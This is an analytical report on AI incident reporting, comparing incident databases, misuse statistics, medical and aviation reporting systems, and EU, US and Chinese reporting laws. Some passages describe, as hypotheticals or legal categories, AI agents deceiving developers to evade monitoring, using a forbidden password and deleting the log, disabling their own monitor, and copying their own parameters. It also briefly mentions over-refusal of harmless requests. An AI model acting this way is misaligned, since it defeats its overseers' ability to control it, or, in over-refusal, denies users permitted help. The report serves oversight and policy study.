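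Near misses are probably the largest gap. If a bank employee corrects a wrong loan decision before the letter goes out, no one is harmed, the press has nothing to report, and only the bank knows. Near misses contain much of the same information as incidents and can also show which safeguard worked. Hoefer argues that they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. Public collections are unlikely to find near misses unless companies report them. Wei and Heim add that the independent databases have little industry support and often lack the information engineers would need to learn from a case. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

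These collections are still good evidence that a type of harm exists, and sometimes the first evidence. But they cannot show how common the harm is, even with duplicates removed, because nobody knows what share of cases they contain.

### Refused requests, closed accounts and threat reports

AI companies have records of people who try to use their models for fraud, hacking or other harmful purposes. They can count the requests a model refused and the accounts staff closed. Some also publish threat reports, which describe particular groups of abusers and what the company did about them. These records include cases that never reach the news, but they leave out abusers the company didn't detect.

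The number of refused requests is the hardest of these figures to interpret. Someone who rewords the same request 30 times can produce 30 refusals. The count also includes harmless requests, such as chemistry homework, that an overly cautious model refuses, and it misses well-disguised harmful requests that the model answers. The total could therefore rise because more people are attempting misuse, because the model has become too cautious or because it has become better at recognising dangerous requests.

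A count of closed accounts is closer to a count of abusers, but one person can open several accounts, and companies close some by mistake. In July 2026, automated moderation at Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. A company that publishes its closures should also publish how many users appealed and how many got their accounts back, though these figures would still miss wrongly banned users who did not appeal.

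Even if every account closure is correct, the number of closures can move in the opposite direction to misuse. Suppose that a company has 10,000 accounts involved in misuse, and it detects and closes 20% of them, or 2,000. The next year, the number of such accounts falls to 6,000, but better tools detect 50% of them, so closures rise to 3,000.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts engaged in misuse | 10,000 | 6,000 |
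| Share detected | 20% | 50% |
| Accounts closed | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Misusing accounts not detected | 8,000 | 3,000 |

Misuse has fallen by 40% and the number of undetected abusers by more than 60%. Closures have risen by half, which could seem alarming if reported alone.

In reality the company knows only the number of closures, so it has to estimate the share of misusing accounts it detects. It can do this by having testers open accounts and imitate known kinds of abuse. If the company's tools catch 40 of 200 test accounts in the first year, the detection rate is probably between 14% and 26%, and 2,000 closures imply between about 8,000 and 14,000 misusing accounts. If they catch 100 of 200 in the second year, 3,000 closures imply between about 5,300 and 7,000. The two ranges do not overlap, so the fall in misuse is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate is reliable only if the testers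 are about as easy to catch as real abusers, who may be more careful and more practised.

Threat reports describe what particular people did, so readers don't have to interpret a total. They are useful for learning about new methods, such as the reported use of ChatGPT by accounts linked to China in a covert campaign targeting American debates on AI policy. But the developer chooses which cases to publish. A fall from ten cases one year to five the next could mean that there was less abuse, that fewer staff were looking for it, or that the developer found the other cases less interesting. The developer can also usually see only the preparation for an attack. It may know that an account wrote 500 misleading posts but not whether anybody read them.

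### The incentive to look less hard

A company can reduce its published misuse figures by detecting less. Suppose the number of misused accounts stays at 10,000, but the company cuts its monitoring staff and its detection rate falls from 20% to 10%. It would close 1,000 accounts instead of 2,000 and could truthfully announce that closures had halved. A company that invested in better detection would report more closures and look worse.

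Legal risk adds to this incentive, because a company that never finds a problem creates no record that could be used against it. A candid incident report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Rewarding a high number of account closures would create the opposite problem, because a company could close accounts on weak evidence to look diligent, and innocent users would lose access. Regulators should therefore not rank companies by closures at all. They could instead ask for the results of tests with simulated abusers, the number of successful appeals and the number of suspicious accounts that staff had no time to review. Independent testers would be preferable, since a company can make its own test easy to pass.

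These more informative figures could also help attackers. If a company publishes that it detects 80% of phishing but only 10% of fake job advertisements, fraudsters know which to try. If it reveals that its software flags accounts after 20 suspicious requests a day, they can stop at 19. Incident reports carry a similar risk because one of the OECD's optional fields is for the steps to reproduce the incident. Engineers need these steps to fix the problem, but others could use them to repeat it. The Morse code trick that emptied the trading bot may work on other bots until their developers learn about it.

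A company could give the regulator its detection rates for each type of abuse in confidence and publish only a broad total some months later. Attack methods need to be shared sooner, because a long delay leaves other companies exposed to them. The regulator could pass a method to other developers immediately and publish it once they have had time to fix the weakness. Developers of open-weight models can warn their users, but they cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

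## What reporting systems in medicine and transport have achieved

The argument for monitoring AI relies heavily on examples from older industries. Stein and colleagues describe monitoring in those industries as at least partly effective. They cite two reviews of hospital incident reporting, a paper on American accident investigators and, as a warning, a study of drug companies. Governments may copy these systems, so it matters how strong the evidence is that they improved safety.

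### From first report to corrective action

A drug safety case often begins with one patient, such as someone who develops jaundice while taking a new antibiotic. The doctor can report the reaction to the regulator or the manufacturer, and analysts then check whether jaundice is reported more often with this drug than with others. A cluster of reports justifies only further investigation, because the infection or another medicine might have damaged the patients' livers. If further evidence supports the link, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may prescribe the drug or take it off the market.

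Aviation has a separate system mainly for mistakes that hurt nobody. A pilot who climbs to the wrong altitude can report the error to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline regulator. NASA removes the pilot's name, looks for the same problem in other reports and alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport with a confusing sign. The FAA generally cannot use the report to punish the pilot unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

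The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant events in other kinds of transport, according to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. Each investigator heads a group on one subject, and the NTSB staffs these groups with people from the "parties" to the accident, such as the FAA, the airline, the unions and the manufacturers. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot force anyone to make them.

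The party system gives a small agency access to a lot of expertise. It also means that an engine maker helps investigate whether its own engine failed. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the system works well under most circumstances despite such conflicts of interest.

### Hospitals: many reports, few measured results

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety*, reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records, and reporting was not clearly better. At one English hospital, the records showed unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, none of which staff had reported. But in an Australian intensive care unit, staff reports cost less than reading records and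 also captured near misses, which the records did not.

The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals changed after receiving reports. Nearly all described corrections to procedures, such as new labels or double checks, but few measured whether harm to patients fell. In one British hospital, medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after two people began checking each dispensed medicine. Chance could explain much of the fall because the numbers are so small, and so could a drop in reporting. Trinity Health, an American hospital group, recorded a 26% fall in deaths (adjusted for how ill patients were) after it introduced a reporting system. It was running other safety programmes at the same time, and the researchers said they could not credit the reporting system alone.

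The clearest successes came from fields with exact definitions, such as blood transfusion and drug reactions. Between 1969 and 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added many reported reactions to drug labels, 75 products left the market over safety concerns, and 11 more came under special restrictions. In Australia, reports of liver damage from the antibiotic flucloxacillin led to a significant fall in its use. It is fairly easy to see how these changes could prevent injuries, because patients cannot react to a drug they don't take. But the evidence covers actions and prescriptions rather than injuries avoided, and the replacement drugs have side effects too.

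Stavropoulou and colleagues chose studies for their relevance and did not grade their quality. They point out that a lack of evidence may reflect the difficulty of measuring safety. Reporting also takes staff time, which its benefits have to justify. They quote an estimate that filling in incident forms took up the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

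*Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, 2023), a later review covering far more reports, reached a similar conclusion. It examined 41 studies containing 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Only 15 of the studies described any corrective action, and none systematically checked whether the corrections lasted.

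The reviewers graded 118 of these actions by how little they relied on people's memory. They rated 27% as strong, such as a better-designed syringe pump, and 31% as weak, such as having a second nurse check the pump's settings. The difference matters in practice. Teaching sessions on incompatible blood transfusions did not change the rate of incidents at a Canadian hospital in the earlier review, but an American hospital that introduced bar codes throughout the transfusion process judged the new system three times as safe as its manual one.

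Goekcimen and colleagues also give a good reason not to rank hospitals by how many reports they file. The number ranged from 1.6 to 103 per 1,000 patient days, a difference that probably reflects reporting habits more than safety. In the studies that recorded who had reported, nurses submitted 84% of reports and doctors 5%, so mistakes in doctors' own work may be missing.

Collecting more reports is not enough to make care safer. By 2018 the NHS's national reporting system had received over 4 million reports, more than three times as many as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was 27 years older. Yet long-term studies had not shown that care had become safer, according to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*.

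Stein and colleagues cite the two reviews to support their claim that hospital reporting works best when it is linked to standardised corrective actions. The advice is sensible, and Goekcimen and colleagues recommend something similar. But neither review compared hospitals with and without standardised corrective actions, so the reviews do not show that the claim is true.

### Fewer deaths in transport

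A crash investigation can lead directly to a safer procedure. USAir Flight 405 crashed in March 1992, killing 27 people. Airlines now routinely spray aircraft with de-icing fluid just before takeoff in freezing rain or snow, a practice that Institutional Investor's *Learning from the Wreckage* credits to the NTSB's report on the crash.

Fielding, Lo and Yang (2011) write in *The National Transportation Safety Board* that the board's recommendations, where regulators and industry adopted them, have been "remarkably effective" in reducing deaths since 1967. They propose the board as a model for other fields, including finance. Deaths did fall, but airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better simulators and collision warnings over the same decades. The board pressed for some of these improvements and had little to do with others, so the fall in total deaths cannot show how much it achieved.

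Comparing different kinds of accident would be a stronger test. If deaths from ice on the wings fell sharply after airlines changed their de-icing procedures, while deaths from unrelated causes stayed level, the new procedures would be the likely reason. Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014), in *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, conclude more cautiously that the board "contributed" to the reduction.

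Stein and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports. Citing Fielding and colleagues, they say that accident monitoring and investigation sharply reduced deaths across transport, but only in high-income countries. Those countries also have newer aircraft, better roads and better-funded regulators, any of which could explain the difference.

Even when reporting and investigation work, the resulting recommendations protect nobody until someone adopts them. A 2010 analysis by News21 and the Center for Public Integrity found that the FAA and the aviation industry acted fastest on the NTSB's recommendations, but still took nearly four years on average. In January 2025, a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Starling Insights' *How Systemic Failures Caused a Deadly Aircraft Collision* (2026) recounts that the NTSB called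 the collision "100% preventable" and said the FAA had ignored repeated warnings, including after a near miss in 2013.

### Drug studies that companies paid for

Regulators also rely on drug companies to study their products after approval, when far more patients take them than in the original trials. These studies are partly meant to find rare side effects, and German law requires companies to register them. For *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety* (2017), Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues obtained the registrations for 2008 to 2010 through freedom of information requests and two lawsuits.

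The companies had registered 558 studies with plans to enrol over a million patients, and had budgeted more than €217 million to pay doctors. Spelsberg and colleagues could not link a single side-effect report in the regulator's public database to any of these studies, and found journal articles for only five. They matched reports to studies by drug and date, so they may have missed some, but a programme of this size should have produced more reports and articles than they found.

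Most of the studies were too small for their stated purpose. The median study planned to enrol 600 patients, but researchers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Many contracts also made the results the company's property and bound doctors to secrecy, which may have discouraged them from reporting side effects to anyone else.

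The post-marketing drug studies may have worked better as marketing than as monitoring. Koch, Schleeff and colleagues (2020) looked at 24 of these studies in *Impact of physicians' participation in non-interventional post-marketing studies on their prescription habits* and found that participating doctors prescribed more of the drug than similar doctors who had not taken part. An AI developer that pays for its own monitoring could likewise choose a sample too small to reveal rare harms and withhold the results. A regulator can guard against this by setting the sample size and publication rights before the study starts.

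### Seven design choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim studied how American incident reporting works in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven features. The table describes ASRS and the reports that medical device makers must send the FDA by the same features.

| Feature | Options | ASRS | Device makers' reports |
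|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, governments and others | Aviation staff to NASA | Companies to the FDA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Mostly hazards and near misses | Harm and malfunctions |
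| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What follows | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Information sharing | Disclosure, possible regulatory action |

The nine industries have several ways to gather information that is spread among many people. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, and pass from local to state and national bodies. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. Their overlap can be useful. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main one.

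Without coordination, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies by taking all the reports and forwarding each one to the right agency. An AI incident could involve a bank, a hospital or a toy, so a similar single entry point would save the person reporting it from having to work out who regulates it.

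Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their cases are therefore a good guide to the options but cannot show that reporting made these industries safe.

### Confidential reports and mandatory reports

The policy goal largely determines the other six choices. A government that wants to learn why systems fail needs candid accounts from the people who made the mistakes, while one that wants to hold companies responsible needs evidence it can use against them. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, because people rarely volunteer facts that could get them fined. They suggest a government with both goals may need two systems.

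Suppose an engineer accidentally gives an AI agent access to a customer's live payroll records instead of a test copy, and a colleague notices before the agent changes anything. Few outsiders will ever hear of the mistake, and the engineer has good reasons to keep quiet, but someone might report it through a confidential channel. If the agent deletes the records and 2,000 people go unpaid, the company cannot easily hide what happened. It would probably report the incident if the law required it to and penalized companies that didn't, though its lawyers might edit the report first.

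Confidential channels matter because harmless events are much more common than harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm, so a rule that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of them. In aviation, the NTSB investigates rare disasters exhaustively, while the industry deals with frequent minor problems largely through a voluntary process, according to Hart's *Commercial Aviation Risk Management*.

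Voluntary reporting systems depend on reporters' trust. Fear of blame and fear of legal penalties are common reasons health workers do not report incidents, according to Health Quality Ontario. A safe harbour, a legal promise that a report will not expose the reporter to certain penalties, can reduce these fears. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Survey answers do not always predict behaviour, but the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which offers a similar protection, has received over two million reports since 1975.

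A safe harbour for AI would have to specify whom it protects and from what. Protecting the engineer from dismissal or a fine does the public little harm, but protecting the company from lawsuits could leave the 2,000 unpaid workers without compensation. One compromise would keep the report out of court but allow the company's logs and emails as evidence.

In a confidential reporting system, staff know who sent a report and can ask that person questions, such as what permissions the AI agent had, before removing the name. Anonymous reports are harder to check because staff cannot ask such questions, but some people will only report anonymously.

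NASA also ran a version of ASRS for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener to take part, because they compete fiercely and guard technical details that others would need to learn from an incident. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

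Companies exploit vague wording in mandatory reporting rules. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which documents about defects it wanted, carmakers denied that problems were safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same fault. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

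Those breach laws also provide some of the better evidence that a reporting duty can change behaviour, because states had different rules that a researcher could compare. Kesari, whose 2023 study Wei and Heim cite, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. In states that closed the encryption loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but these studies isolate the effect of a rule, which most of the hospital studies do not.

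### Crash reports for automated driving

Two American systems already collect mandatory reports about products that use AI. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was operating within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule covers self-driving vehicles and vehicles with "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises.

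The agency's first published figures, from July 2021 to mid-May 2022, contained 392 crashes with Level 2 systems and 130 with self-driving ones. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but this does not show that its cars were more dangerous. Tesla had many such vehicles on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. The reports also omit miles driven, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

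Other defects make the records hard to use. A manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash, so a count of reports will include some crashes twice. Companies can withhold their descriptions of crashes as confidential business information. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle, so the count could fall after that date even if the roads were no safer.

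### Reports on AI medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients may report too, but manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database, according to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite. The FDA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that the number of reports cannot be used to work out how often a device fails.

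The FDA's reporting system for medical devices is better suited to recording a broken pump than a wrong prediction. If a program that looks for tumours in scans misses one in 20, as its maker said it would, a missed tumour is not obviously a malfunction, and the doctor may not discover it for a year. If the program begins to miss one in ten because a hospital has bought a new scanner, someone can detect the change only by comparing the program's results with later diagnoses across many patients. In 2025, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

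### Where the analogy weakens

These devices have a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single approved use and may both write wedding speeches and assess loan applications. A regulator that withdrew the model because of unfair loan refusals would also take it away from everyone who used it for something else. Restricting the lending product would usually make more sense, but regulators can do that only if reports identify the product as well as the model.

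Models also change much faster than medicines. A tablet usually contains the same active ingredient as one sold ten years ago, so reports about it can accumulate. If analysts needed 30 reports to recognise a pattern and received five a month, they would take six months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. If recommendations took four years, as in aviation, they would concern a model that few people still used.

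The same speed can help with repairs. An airline has to modify its aircraft one by one, whereas the host of a model can change it for all users in a day. But a language model's failures are probabilistic, and Wei and Heim note that they are harder to patch than ordinary security flaws. A fix may make a dangerous answer rarer without eliminating it, so someone still has to measure how often it occurs.

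Finally, AI incidents can be harder for the people affected to notice than train crashes. A loan applicant, for example, may not know that software made the decision. Medicine has a similar problem with side effects that patients cannot feel, and doctors partly solve it. A German analysis, *Frequent Adverse Drug Reactions, and Medication Groups under Suspicion*, found that patients more often reported what they had noticed themselves, while physicians more often reported findings that require medical expertise. Someone who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot usually has no professional watching for the signs.

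Even people who recognise the harm may not report it to a public body. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% complained to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. For AI, most complaints would probably go to the application developer, and a regulator would see few of them unless the developer was required to pass them on.

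## Incident reporting duties in the EU, the United States and China

Several governments now have laws requiring companies to report AI incidents to a public body. The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois require reports from developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. China relies mainly on its rules for generative AI services and for cybersecurity incidents. The US federal government has published voluntary guidance on AI incidents.

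| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | New York | China: cybersecurity incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | National reporting measures |
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Network operator |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse |
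| First report due | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code of practice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
| Recipient | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Sector regulator and police, or provincial cyberspace office |
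| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Office, otherwise set nationally | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Set by the Cybersecurity Law and other laws |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | November 2025 |

In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The provider of a system is usually the application developer, and the provider of a model is the model developer. Where the EU sets a maximum fine as both a sum and a percentage, the higher figure is normally the limit.

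### High-risk systems: Article 73

Article 73 covers systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and biometrics, and AI in some regulated products. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the product safety regulator) of the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

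- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because many high-risk systems only advise people. If a program misreads a scan and a doctor relying on it gives the patient the wrong treatment, the program's error still led to the harm, even though the doctor made the decision. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 sets out this definition but does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models.

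A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limit falls to ten days if someone has died. According to Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, it is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". If an employer warns the maker of a CV-screening tool on 1 March that the tool seems to reject women unfairly, and the maker's engineers find a probable cause on 6 March, the maker cannot wait until 16 March to report it.

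The provider may submit an incomplete first report, but it must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it has told the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. Under Article 73, providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, which avoids some duplicate reports.

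A deployer, such as an employer, that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. This could help because the maker of a CV tool may know an applicant's score but not who got the job, although the employer still has to notice that something is wrong.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July, changed who receives some of these reports. If the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the provider reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office then informs the authority in the provider's country. A firm that builds a CV tool on another company's model would therefore report to a national authority, while a developer selling a similar tool built on its own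 model would report to the AI Office. Exceptions include systems provided by banks and police forces.

The amendment also gives the AI Office firmer powers over the systems it supervises. The office can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those, such as Article 73, that are missing from the Act's general list of finable offences. If a company resists an investigation, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office can recover its costs when it establishes a breach.

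### Why the Article 73 duty does not yet work

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). It kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, providers have no high-risk systems to report on, so the reporting duty has little or no practical effect.

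The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators say they delayed the rules because technical standards arrived late and national supervisory bodies were set up slowly, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

Systems already on sale by the relevant date get a longer exemption. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully sold just one unit of a type and model by then can keep selling identical units under the exemption. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 73 for years. Software rarely stays the same for that long, and replacing the underlying model might count as a significant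 change, but the exemption still gives providers a reason to delay improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The Commission also missed the Act's 2 August 2025 deadline for the guidance, publishing only a draft that September. It took comments until 7 November and planned for a final version to apply from August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025).

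Critics object that the draft assumes one system causes one identifiable event. The Act's definition encourages this assumption by referring to "an AI system" in the singular. Suppose a hospital uses one program to rank patients by urgency and another, from a different provider, to allocate beds. Each works as its maker intended, but the second misinterprets the first one's scores, and a patient dies waiting. Both providers might reasonably report the death, or each might think the other should. Neither has all the logs, and under the standard procedure each is expected to investigate its own product.

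Harm that builds up slowly causes a similar problem. If a lending model wrongly refuses a few people from one district every day, it may be unclear which refusal makes the pattern serious and starts the 15 days. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also notes that the threshold for serious incidents is hard to assess uniformly. Regulators in two countries could therefore receive very different numbers of reports about similar systems. Guidance could reduce these problems by allowing joint reports and telling providers to assess repeated small harms together.

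### General-purpose models: Article 55

Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since August 2026.

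"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, sets deadlines for the first report. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
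| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

As in Article 73, the model's involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keeps the records for at least five years. A company that has not signed the code still has to comply with Article 55, but has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

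The five-day category goes further than Article 73, because a serious security breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt. It also covers a model that copies its own parameters out of the company's control, which is the EU rules' closest equivalent to the American idea of a control incident. An AI agent that ignores its instructions without breaching security would probably not qualify, unless it caused one of the other harms.

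The code asks for more detail than most reporting laws. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. The root cause analysis, which can follow later, should describe the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Companies also report related patterns from their own monitoring, including near misses, but a regulator would learn about these only after a serious incident had occurred.

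The chatbot in the earlier example, which recommends a dangerous dose, may be a general assistant that is not on the high-risk list, in which case Article 73 would not apply. Under Article 55, the model's developer would have to report the user's illness if it was serious. But if another firm built the chatbot, the developer may never find out about it. The code partly addresses this by having signatories look for incidents in news stories, police reports, research papers and incident databases, and by having them tell other firms and users how to report problems.

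The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. According to Act legal, the Commission gives an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may somewhat reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not settle whether an injured person could use the facts in the report in court.

### The four critical safety incidents in US state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. There are four kinds:

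1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

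The first three categories require actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and that involves certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Under the first category, a developer would not have to report that a criminal group had stolen the parameters of an advanced model if nobody had yet been hurt, whereas a signatory to the EU code would have to report the same theft within five days.

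Only the fourth category covers events without injury or damage. It applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider deception notoriously hard to define, because it may depend on what an AI agent intended or tried to hide.

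Suppose an agent doing routine programming work uses a password it was told not to use and then deletes the log entry. The deletion looks deceptive, and nobody was testing for it, but developers could disagree in good faith about whether it demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer who thinks the model is learning to evade oversight would file a report, while one who thinks it was clumsily tidying up a file would not.

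SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's default threshold. They must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

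A report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. This takes little work, but officials may have to ask for almost everything they need to understand the cause. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials need investigative powers for that purpose.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face the civil penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

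New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, so a company reporting the same event in both states would in practice have to meet New York's deadline. Matias and Zhang object that thresholds based on developers and computing power miss much of the harm agents can do, and their objection applies in California too. A capable model trained more efficiently could also stay below a limit on computing operations.

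*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain some ability to check their claims. The study treats how to sort incident reports by importance as one of California's main choices in implementing the law. It also calls on the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A narrow definition of a reportable incident works against that aim because it limits which reports officials receive and can sort.

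### What the US federal government asks for

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

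Several of the earlier practices would make reports more useful. Companies should agree in advance on what counts as an incident or a near miss and how to score its severity. They should run drills and create a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has misbehaved. Without such a channel, a small business whose website an agent has disrupted would have to work out which department of an AI company to contact. Companies should also collect and keep evidence, because without it they can report little about the cause.

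The agencies have described their definition inconsistently. The guidance covers significant uninstructed actions whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, while the press release from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent disabled its own monitor but staff stopped it before it did anything else, the incident would fit the guidance's definition, but a company that read only the press release might reasonably not count it. The NSA also encourages all organisations using AI to adopt the practices, a much wider group than the main audience named in the guidance.

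*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the government's most detailed advice so far on securing the isolated environments in which companies test models. The advice is not legally binding. It urges companies to use outside auditors, to involve executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, and not to rely solely on AI to monitor other AI.

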